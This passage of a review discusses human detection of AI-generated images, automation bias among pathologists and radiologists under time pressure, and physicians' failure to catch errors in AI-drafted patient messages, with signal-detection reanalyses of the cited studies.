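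Zhou's aid was simulated, like the one in the dot experiments, and had a fixed error rate that the participants knew from the start. A current AI model's error rate can vary by the kind of question. The model may be nearly always right on one kind and often wrong on another that looks similar, so a reviewer has to learn how reliable it is on each, usually from fewer known errors than these participants saw.

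## Spotting flaws in AI-generated images at different viewing times

The evidence in the dot experiments filled the whole image, but in an AI-generated picture it may be a single badly drawn finger at the edge of a crowd, which a reviewer has to find before giving it any weight. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested how much time this takes by limiting how long people could look. The study used images from diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern.

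The researchers ran a public website where visitors saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was a real photograph or AI-generated. In 2024, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers. The viewing-time results come from the main phase, in which 37,568 people judged pictures from a set of 149 real photographs and 450 AI images made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The team generated more than 3,000 images and kept ones that did not look artificial at first glance. Visitors learned the correct answer after every picture. From the sixth picture on, the site set the viewing time at random to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or left it unlimited.

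### What a longer look adds

| Viewing time | AI images identified | Photographs identified | d' | AI images that most people took for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.17 | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.48 | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | about 1.58 | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | about 1.65 | 17% |
| No limit | about 82% | about 77% | about 1.65 | 17% |

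The d' values are calculated from the percentages, counting a correctly identified AI image as a hit and a photograph called AI-generated as a false alarm. Accuracy on photographs levelled off by five seconds, so the calculations for the later rows use 77%, on the assumption that it stayed there.

The first four extra seconds helped equally with AI images and photographs, raising d' by about 0.3 without moving the criterion. The next 15 seconds raised d' by roughly half as much and helped only with AI images. This makes sense if people spend the extra time looking for flaws, because a longer search can turn up a flaw in an AI image but can't prove that a photograph is real.

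Viewing time affected accuracy on some images far more than average. The share of people who recognised one image as AI-generated was 27% after one second and 70% after 20 seconds. Even with unlimited viewing time, about one in six AI images still fooled most people.

The researchers left out pictures that more than 90% of people judged correctly, which removed 68 AI images but only four photographs. Including them would raise accuracy, mostly on AI images, so the changes in accuracy across viewing times are more informative than the absolute percentages.

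In Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*, Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, describes taking a few more seconds as a simple intervention. This is good advice for someone scrolling through a feed, but a reviewer who already spends 20 seconds on each image would gain little from it on average.

### Five kinds of flaw

Kamali and colleagues sorted the flaws into five kinds. They looked for each kind in the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of people had correctly identified, and compared what they found with 34,675 comments in which visitors explained why a picture seemed AI-generated.

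| Kind of flaw | Example | Share of the harder images | Share of comments | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Extra or missing fingers, an overlong neck | 51% | 61% | 59% | 63% |
| Style | Waxy skin, film-like lighting | 39% | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Function | Slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket | 59% | 21% | 55% | 60% |
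| Physics | Shadows that point in different directions | 9% | 15% | – | – |
| Social plausibility | Swimwear at a funeral | 6% | 4% | – | – |

Functional flaws were the most common kind in the harder images, but people seldom mentioned them. Longer viewing helped most with these flaws. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional flaws and by 11% on images with anatomical or stylistic ones. People look at faces and hands first, whereas a functional flaw is often in an object away from the main subject, and the viewer has to know how that object works. One picture of a tennis player had a lopsided racket with slack strings, and only 54% of people identified it as AI-generated.

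The evidence for this ranking is only suggestive. The comments cover all the AI images, including easy ones with glaring anatomical errors, while the researchers' own count covers only the harder ones. The language model GPT-3.5 sorted the comments. Many images have several flaws, so a person viewing an image of someone holding an impossible sandwich may have noticed the waxy skin instead. Flaws of physics and social plausibility were too rare for the researchers to analyze by viewing time.

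A cue that people notice easily may still be a poor guide. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants said which features they had used to judge faces, and only one, skin smoothness, was diagnostic.

### Scene complexity and curation

Kamali and colleagues conclude that AI images become easier to detect as scenes become more complex, but their averages only partly support this. Portraits were the hardest to detect, with an average d' of 1.16. The average rose to about 1.44 for full-body pictures of one person and for posed groups, then fell to 1.29 for candid groups, the most complex scenes. Portraits have simple poses and blurred backgrounds, which leave few places for a flaw to appear. Many real portraits are also retouched, which makes them look artificial too. Candid group pictures have many more places where a flaw could appear, but perhaps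 too many for viewers to check.

The team's selection of images made a large difference to detection rates. To measure this, they generated at least 11 new images from the prompt for each of 39 chosen images and used all 482 of them. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. The gap in detection rates was 31 percentage points for chosen images that 30 to 50% of people had detected, but 4 points for those that more than 80% had detected. Part of that pattern is expected, because an image that fooled unusually many people will tend to be harder to detect than others from the same prompt.

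Selection like this is routine outside the laboratory. A designer who generates a dozen versions and submits the best-looking one has already discarded the obvious failures, so the flaws that reach the reviewer are mostly ones the designer missed.

### Made by AI, or defective?

People on the website judged where a picture came from, not whether anything was wrong with it. Suppose a sports shop orders an AI-generated poster of a tennis player. The reviewer knows that the image is AI-generated and must decide whether the shop can print it. If the image has no visible fault, the reviewer should accept it, although the experiment would count that as a miss. Slack racket strings are a good reason to reject the poster. Glossy skin may be a strong sign of AI, but it cannot help the reviewer tell bad posters from good ones if every image from the tool has it.

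The images a reviewer should accept also differ between the experiment and the shop. False alarms in the experiment came from real photographs, some of which contain odd things for ordinary reasons. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide to the five kinds of flaw, gives the example of a suspicious-looking blue tape armband that Ukrainian soldiers wore to identify themselves. The shop's reviewer would have to separate defective AI images from sound ones, and the experiment did not measure how often people reject sound AI images. Its d' values therefore cannot be used to estimate how well reviewers find defects. The experiment also does not show that 17% of AI images contain defects nobody can see. Some of the images that fooled people had no obvious fault, but others had several. One picture had errors in a woman's hand, a table and the wall panels,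 and only 38% of people identified it as AI-generated.

The finding that people are slow to notice functional flaws is the most likely to carry over to reviewers, since they have to look at the racket whether or not they know the picture is AI-generated. Knowing this might or might not make them search harder. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) comes closer to a reviewer's situation. Participants saw 52 images, all AI-generated, and marked one or two points where they saw traces of AI. But the instructions counted anything that seemed artificial as a trace, and without flawless images for comparison, the survey could not measure how often people mark a fault that isn't there.

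People can rely partly on traces unrelated to content when judging whether AI has edited an image. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged without a time limit whether pictures were real or partly edited by AI. The editing tool also leaves barely visible traces outside the edited area. When the researchers removed these, participants' sensitivity (d') fell from 0.92 to 0.73. The lost sensitivity, about a fifth of the total, would not have helped someone check whether the edit itself looked right.

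Sometimes the problem with a picture is that AI made it, as when a customer claims a refund using an AI-generated photograph of spoiled food. Insurers, online shops and courts need to know whether a picture is AI-generated.

### Newer image generators

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied pictures of dented cars, cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts. They paired 200 real photographs with images from six generators current in late 2025 and early 2026, and kept every image. Each of 136 untrained people judged 20 pictures. They wrongly called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. Detection of AI images ranged from 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

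People rejected close to 50% of the images from Google's model and 35.8% of real photographs. Those rates give a d' of 0.33, which is very low but above zero, compared with 1.84 for Qwen-Image-Plus. Tan and colleagues describe the result for Google's model as indistinguishable from chance because it is close to 50%, but the proper baseline is the rejection rate for real photographs. The generators worked from the same descriptions and the same people judged the results, so this comparison is better evidence that visible cues are fading than one with the 2024 website, which used different subjects and hand-picked images.

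People in this study chose their own pace, and the slowest fifth of answers was less accurate (60.6%) than the fastest fifth (72.0%). This is consistent with a benefit from longer viewing, because people spend more time on pictures they find difficult, so slow answers can be less accurate even if the extra time helps.

As real cues become harder to see, people also mistake normal features for flaws. Participants rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, for reasons that included creases, warping and uneven alignment, which are all normal on thermal paper. Everyday knowledge sometimes helped more than close inspection. One participant recognised an AI image of burnt toast beside fresh tomatoes by reasoning that nobody would put the two on one plate.

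Accuracy was also poor in other recent studies. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users were right 54% of the time on difficult, hand-picked Midjourney images, after looking for 7.3 seconds on average. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar problem with the faces of people the viewer already knows. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), accuracy fell further after images had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. Most participants in that study said they lean towards "AI" when they cannot decide, yet those in one of the two groups identified only about 40% of the AI images, presumably because they felt sure that many of the others were real. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a test set for automatic detectors, uses even newer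 generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

### Does training move d' or only the criterion?

Someone who has just seen fifty AI images with their flaws circled may get better at finding flaws, or may simply start calling more pictures fake. Three studies let us separate these two effects. A negative change in c, the response criterion, means people became more willing to call a picture AI-generated.

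| Training | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, five minutes, ordinary observers | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Faces, five minutes, super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Short written tips | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| The same tips with example images | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Half-hour talk for intelligence analysts | +0.36 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The first two rows come from *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, which uses an older technique than diffusion. Without training, ordinary observers had a d' of −0.49, meaning they called real faces fake more often than they called AI faces fake. Training that pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, raised their d' to roughly zero.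 It raised super-recognisers' d' from zero to 0.74.

Gray and colleagues also showed other participants a real and an AI face side by side and asked which was fake. Being readier to say "fake" doesn't help in this task, yet trained participants still did better, so at least part of the gain was in sensitivity. Trained participants also took longer. Among ordinary observers judging single faces, typical response times were 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 seconds without. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from looking longer, and telling people to slow down might have achieved part of it.

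Written tips improved detection of AI images mainly by shifting people's criterion, making them more willing to call any image AI-generated. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short trainings among 1,200 people in the United States. Tips with example images raised detection of AI images from 61% to 74%, while accuracy on real photographs fell from 84% to 80%. If d', the ability to tell the two apart, had stayed the same, the shift in criterion alone would have produced about 9 of those 13 points. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their statistical tests on this were inconclusive. Ten practice rounds with feedback but no explanation did not improve detection. Two weeks later, none of the five trainings had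 a significant effect.

The best evidence for a gain in sensitivity comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). An expert showed 32 US government analysts 50 AI images and seven photographs, and warned them that real pictures can contain odd details too. The test images came from the 2024 website, and the analysts could look at them for as long as they wanted.

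However, the paper overstates the benefit of training, which was about 5.5 percentage points rather than the reported 9. One group judged image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. Untrained analysts were right 72% of the time on set A and 68% on set B, compared with 78% and 73% for trained analysts. The paper's figure is the difference between the two groups' gains. Since both groups had the training, its effect cancels out of that difference, which mostly reflects set A being easier. The paper also attributes the improvement mainly to real photographs, but comparing trained and untrained analysts directly shows gains of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on photographs. The estimates of d' and c avoid the problem because they average over both groups.

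All three trainings covered flaws typical of particular generators, and the researchers tested them on images from 2024 or from older techniques. It is unknown whether such training would help with images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which have far fewer visible flaws. For the rejected receipts, Tan and colleagues recommend teaching people what ordinary photographic imperfections look like, since participants were already checking the text and symbols for errors.

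## Pathologists using AI estimates under time pressure

Unlike people in the image experiments, a pathologist working with AI may see a machine's answer beside the slide. Time pressure can therefore affect both how well they read the slide and how much they rely on the answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied both effects in *Stuck on Suggestions*, with 28 experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in pieces of tissue.

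The tumour cell percentage is the share of cells in a sample that are tumour cells, measured by number, not area. Counting the cells is accurate but slow, so pathologists usually estimate by eye, and their estimates differ widely. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that level, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

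Of the 28 experts, 25 were qualified pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 image patches alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the patches had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector trained on only one of the study's three image collections. Its estimates were very accurate on about half of the patches and substantially too high or too low on the rest.

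### Accuracy and overturned judgments

| | No timer | 10-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct first judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

With the AI, the average error over both halves fell from 14.4 points to 12.0, which was statistically significant. The evidence that the timer increased error is weaker. The timer raised the error of experts working alone by 1.7 points, which was just significant in a one-sided test, but its effect over both rounds together was not significant.

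Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of harmful advice by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% cutoff. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the cutoff in the second round after being on the other side in the first. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The 38 harmful switches make up 7% of all aided estimates, similar to the 6 to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields.

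Pathologists' errors were smaller on average with the AI, even though slightly more of their switches towards its estimates were harmful than helpful. This is possible because an estimate can move from 80% to a more accurate 65% without crossing the threshold for sequencing a sample. That improvement doesn't help a laboratory that only needs to know whether it can sequence the sample.

The 7% is the share of all 560 estimates in which an expert abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. It understates the chance that an expert who is right will follow wrong advice, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the experts had, say, 150 opportunities to make such a switch, 38 switches would mean that they did so about a quarter of the time.

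The AI may not have caused all 38 switches. The unaided round always came first, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Estimates by eye vary, so an expert who first put a sample at 22% might have put it at 28% two weeks later without any advice. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often experts crossed the threshold away from the AI's estimate, which would give some idea of how many switches happen by chance.

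Wrong advice overturned correct judgments equally often with and without the timer, but the resulting errors were 8.4 points larger with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. However, with 19 cases in each condition and such varied errors, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, adds that experts moved further towards the wrong advice with the timer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.65 with the timer and 0.58 without. This is consistent with the researchers' conclusion, but it comes from the same 38 cases.

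### Weight of advice

A common measure of reliance on a numerical suggestion is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the AI's estimate a weight of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

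Rosbach and colleagues describe a systematic shift towards the AI's number as anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to be pulled towards a number they have already seen. In the classic anchoring experiments the number was irrelevant, so any pull was a mistake. But an AI's estimate is evidence about the tissue, and an expert who ignored it would usually do worse. If the AI and the expert err independently and neither is biased, the best combination weights each estimate by its reliability, as with sight and touch. The AI's estimate should then get a weight of 0.5 if the AI is exactly as accurate as the expert, and 0.8 if its typical error is half the expert's.

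In this experiment, the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. If both sets of errors were normally distributed, these counts imply that the AI's typical error was about a sixth smaller and that experts should have given its estimates a weight of about 0.6. That weight should be lower if the AI occasionally made very large errors, which seems likely given how badly it did on some patches.

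The experts' weighting was close to this. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. On average, then, the experts showed no sign of trusting the AI too much. They did give it more weight than people usually give advice. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, although general practitioners in one study moved 54% of the way towards an algorithm's assessment of cancer risk.

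A reviewer should also give good advice more weight than bad advice. The researchers fitted the model separately to cases in which the AI was closer to the truth than the expert and cases in which it was further away. The coefficient for the AI's advice was 0.74 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. The researchers conclude that the experts discounted poor advice but could not fully disregard it.

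All of these coefficients probably overstate the AI's influence, because the order of the rounds was fixed. Suppose the true value is 50%, the expert's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. Two weeks later the expert ignores the AI, looks at the slide again and says 50%. The weight of advice is 0.5, although the advice had no effect. Such cases don't average out, because a fresh look and a reasonably good AI both tend towards the truth. If the experts' errors in the two rounds were unrelated and the AI was about as accurate as they were, its coefficient could be around 0.4 even if nobody had looked at its estimates. People tend to repeat their errors on the same slide, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but measuring it would require a group that did both rounds without the AI. The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice, since an expert's second estimate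 will tend to be nearer the AI's when the AI is closer to the truth, even if the expert ignores it.

A weight also doesn't show why someone changed their estimate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram rating after seeing the AI's assessment. The cases were split fairly evenly between those where the AI had pointed out something the resident had overlooked, those where the resident trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, and those where the reason was unclear. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The pathology experts' confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

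Some of that extra confidence may be unjustified. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same design and found that experts relied more on the AI when its advice matched their own mistaken first estimate. Agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right if, for example, an unusual stain has misled both the pathologist and the AI. Time pressure weakened the tendency to rely on matching advice but increased reliance on the AI overall.

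### Does time pressure increase reliance?

In the main analysis, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 without the timer to 0.48 with it, while the coefficient for the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts relied more on the AI to save mental effort.

Good weighting would produce a similar shift. The experts' unaided error was 13% larger with the timer, and its variance about 27% larger, while the AI was as accurate as before. Without the timer, the experts gave the AI 0.42 of the total weight. If that was the right share, the right share with the timer would be about 0.48, and they gave it 0.49. They may have given the AI more weight simply because their own estimates had become worse.

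Reliance may also not have risen at all. The researchers' significance test used a different measure, which divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's estimate. The average was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This measure ignores direction. If the AI's estimate is 60%, an expert who goes from 40% to 30% scores 0.25, although the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5. Inconsistency alone therefore raises the score. In the same example, an expert who ignores the AI and drifts 5 points up or down at random averages 0.21, and one who drifts 10 points averages 0.38. The countdown could have raised the score by making estimates more erratic, even if experts relied on the AI no more than before.

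Target-detection experiments provide stronger evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) for this finding. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated drone task that varied both the quality of the aid and the time available. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Haste alone would have worsened performance in both conditions, so this pattern is a good sign that reliance rose.

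Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain how time pressure can help people use a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to overrule the aid and did worse than the aid alone, as did most participants in the dot experiments. They followed the aid when they had little time, and matched or beat its performance. The benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

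The usual counterexample is a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey (2022), but accounts of it differ. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on an aid when time is short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, use it to support the opposite concern. They report that participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray image. Time pressure affected performance with and without the aid, they write, and participants agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. To tell which reading is right, we would need to know how often participants accepted wrong recommendations when they had more time.

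In a closely related experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-rayed bag for a gun or knife. Each person did half of the trials alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7% and sensitivity, on a scale similar to d', from 2.81 to 1.96. The loss did not differ significantly with and without the aid. The criterion also rose, from −0.24 to −0.05, so hurried participants needed more evidence before calling a bag dangerous. Part of that shift may have occurred because the task counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat".

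Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Rice's because their time limits were milder, their aid was less reliable and their task was fairly easy. They think participants were sensible not to rely much on the aid, since average accuracy was 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it. This argument fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group. The 5-second group was about as accurate as the aid, but its sensitivity was well below the aid's 2.59, so to weight the aid well, these participants would have needed to rely on it more than the 10-second group did.

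The findings can be reconciled if time pressure both makes people's own evidence worse, which is a reason to rely on an aid, and leaves them less time to judge whether the aid is right. Reliance should rise most when the time limit is severe, the task is hard and the aid gives a simple answer that is usually correct, as in Rice's experiments. If the aid is no better than the person, time pressure may just make people search less well. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require an experiment that varied the time limit, task difficulty and the aid's accuracy together.

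In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, and giving them more information about the aid's reasoning did not make up for the lost time. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024), people doing a simulated medical search looked at less of the image when they were hurried, and also when they had an aid. People and the aid together did worse than the aid alone.

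How far these findings apply to a pathology department is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' time pressure comes from the number of cases they have to finish, not from a countdown on each slide. Pathologists can spend longer on a difficult case by hurrying through easy ones, which the study's countdown did not allow.

### How much harm wrong advice can do

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, shows the effect of wrong advice more directly. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system but actually simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The figures below are from Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation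 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Choosing a different category from the AI counts as rejecting its suggestion. Inexperienced readers rejected 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones. Their d', the signal detection measure of how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones, was therefore about zero. Very experienced readers rejected 17.7% of the right suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.8. These d' values are slightly too low if some readers replaced a wrong suggestion with another wrong category. All three groups rejected right suggestions at nearly the same rate, so the very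 experienced readers were better at noticing the AI's errors rather than more suspicious of it in general.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% presumably combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. The study did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, but unaided accuracy would presumably lie between the two figures. If inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time on their own, for example, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right advice raised it by about 20.

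Sánchez points out that the suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The error rate strongly affects the overall harm. With 30% of suggestions wrong, a 60-point drop means 18 extra errors per 100 mammograms for inexperienced readers, and the smaller drop for very experienced readers means 11. These totals are upper limits, for the reason just given, but they use the same kind of denominator as the pathologists' 7%. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and readers behaved the same way, the inexperienced group would make about one extra error per 100. However, readers might check the AI less if it were hardly ever wrong.

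Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study that did include an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The problem may therefore have less to do with trust in machines than with how people use advice when they are unsure.

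According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch's proposed remedies include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions. Readers could use the probabilities to decide which suggestions deserve less weight, but having such information made no detectable difference to participants in the dot experiments. There is some evidence that AI advice weakens the feeling of accountability. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. Ratings were also slightly lower under the shorter time limit.

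### Experience

In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Only two people were in the lowest band, and the researchers used the measure that ignores direction, so the experienced experts may just have been more consistent. Reliance also fell slightly with confidence in the unaided round and rose with confidence in the aided round. Experts rated their confidence in the aided round after settling on an estimate, so that confidence may have been a result of agreeing with the AI rather than a cause.

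Relying less on AI advice is an advantage only when the advice is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may also underuse accurate advice. The mammography results are more encouraging because very experienced readers corrected more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. When it did, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. With so few readers, one unusually cautious or trusting person could have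 changed any of these figures considerably.

Experts sometimes follow aids more than novices do, as Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) found in the comparison of certified baggage screeners with novices mentioned earlier. One explanation is that "following" an aid includes agreeing with it for one's own reasons. A screener who can see the knife will agree with a correct alarm even if the alarm had no influence. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with aids of varying quality. When screeners did well unaided, they were confident and benefited only slightly from the aid, but an aid with a high d' helped them a lot when they did less well. How readily they complied with an alarm depended on the share of alarms that were correct.

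## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, which the doctor can send, edit or replace. Unlike a pathologist who disagrees with an AI's estimate and can compare two numbers, the doctor has to check several paragraphs of fluent prose, and the most dangerous fault may be something the draft leaves out.

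In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. The researchers checked whether each physician edited out the errors before sending the replies.

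The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, and that seven to nine sent the faulty draft without any edits. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At that rate, review would reduce the share of faulty messages only from 22% to about 15%.

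These figures also imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful checking would have wrongly concluded that these physicians had checked the drafts carefully.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 agreed that they were trustworthy. At least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had just sent one or more faulty replies.

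### What would have revealed each error

| Error in the draft | Kind | What a physician would generally need to check |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt medication name | Commission | The patient's medication list, or their own memory of the name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Commission | The current official recommendations |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | The symptoms in the message, and risk factors such as recent surgery |
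| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Omission | The symptoms in the message, and any history of diabetes |

An error of commission puts something wrong into the text, while an error of omission leaves out something that should be there. A misspelt name is itself a cue, since an attentive reader can see that the word looks odd. Outdated vaccination advice is harder to spot because it looks normal to a physician whose own knowledge is equally out of date, but it is at least in the text, so the physician could decide to look it up.

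When the error is an omission, the draft contains no such sentence. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Like a stomach virus, it often causes vomiting and stomach pain, but it also often causes thirst and frequent urination. A reply with the usual advice about stomach viruses could be accurate in every sentence and still put the child's life at risk, so proofreading it more carefully would not help. The physician has to use cues in the patient's message and medical record to work out what a safe reply must contain, then notice that the draft leaves it out. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this error.

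*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader must notice what is missing. Human checking can work well on other errors, and the paper reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of these errors are presumably wrong words, which a reader can see.

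### Do people and AI miss the same errors?

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and errors of commission. This is only weak evidence that people find the two kinds equally hard to catch, because with 20 physicians and two drafts of each kind, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. The result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Some physicians may have seen the misspelt medication name and thought it too trivial to fix, which would make errors of commission look harder to detect than they are.

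Fox and colleagues found that AI judges detected added or altered facts far more reliably than omissions. These judges are language models that read the transcript of a consultation and flag problems in the clinical note that an AI has drafted from it. The test set has 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with a single fact removed, added or altered. The researchers tried eight simple judge designs, all using a GPT-family model without extended reasoning. When the error was added or altered content, the designs scored the flawed note lower than the sound one in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

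In practice a judge sees only one note, so the rate at which it flags sound notes matters too. The d' values below are calculated from the flag rates.

| AI judge | Flags added or altered content | Flags omissions | Flags sound notes | d', added or altered | d', omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
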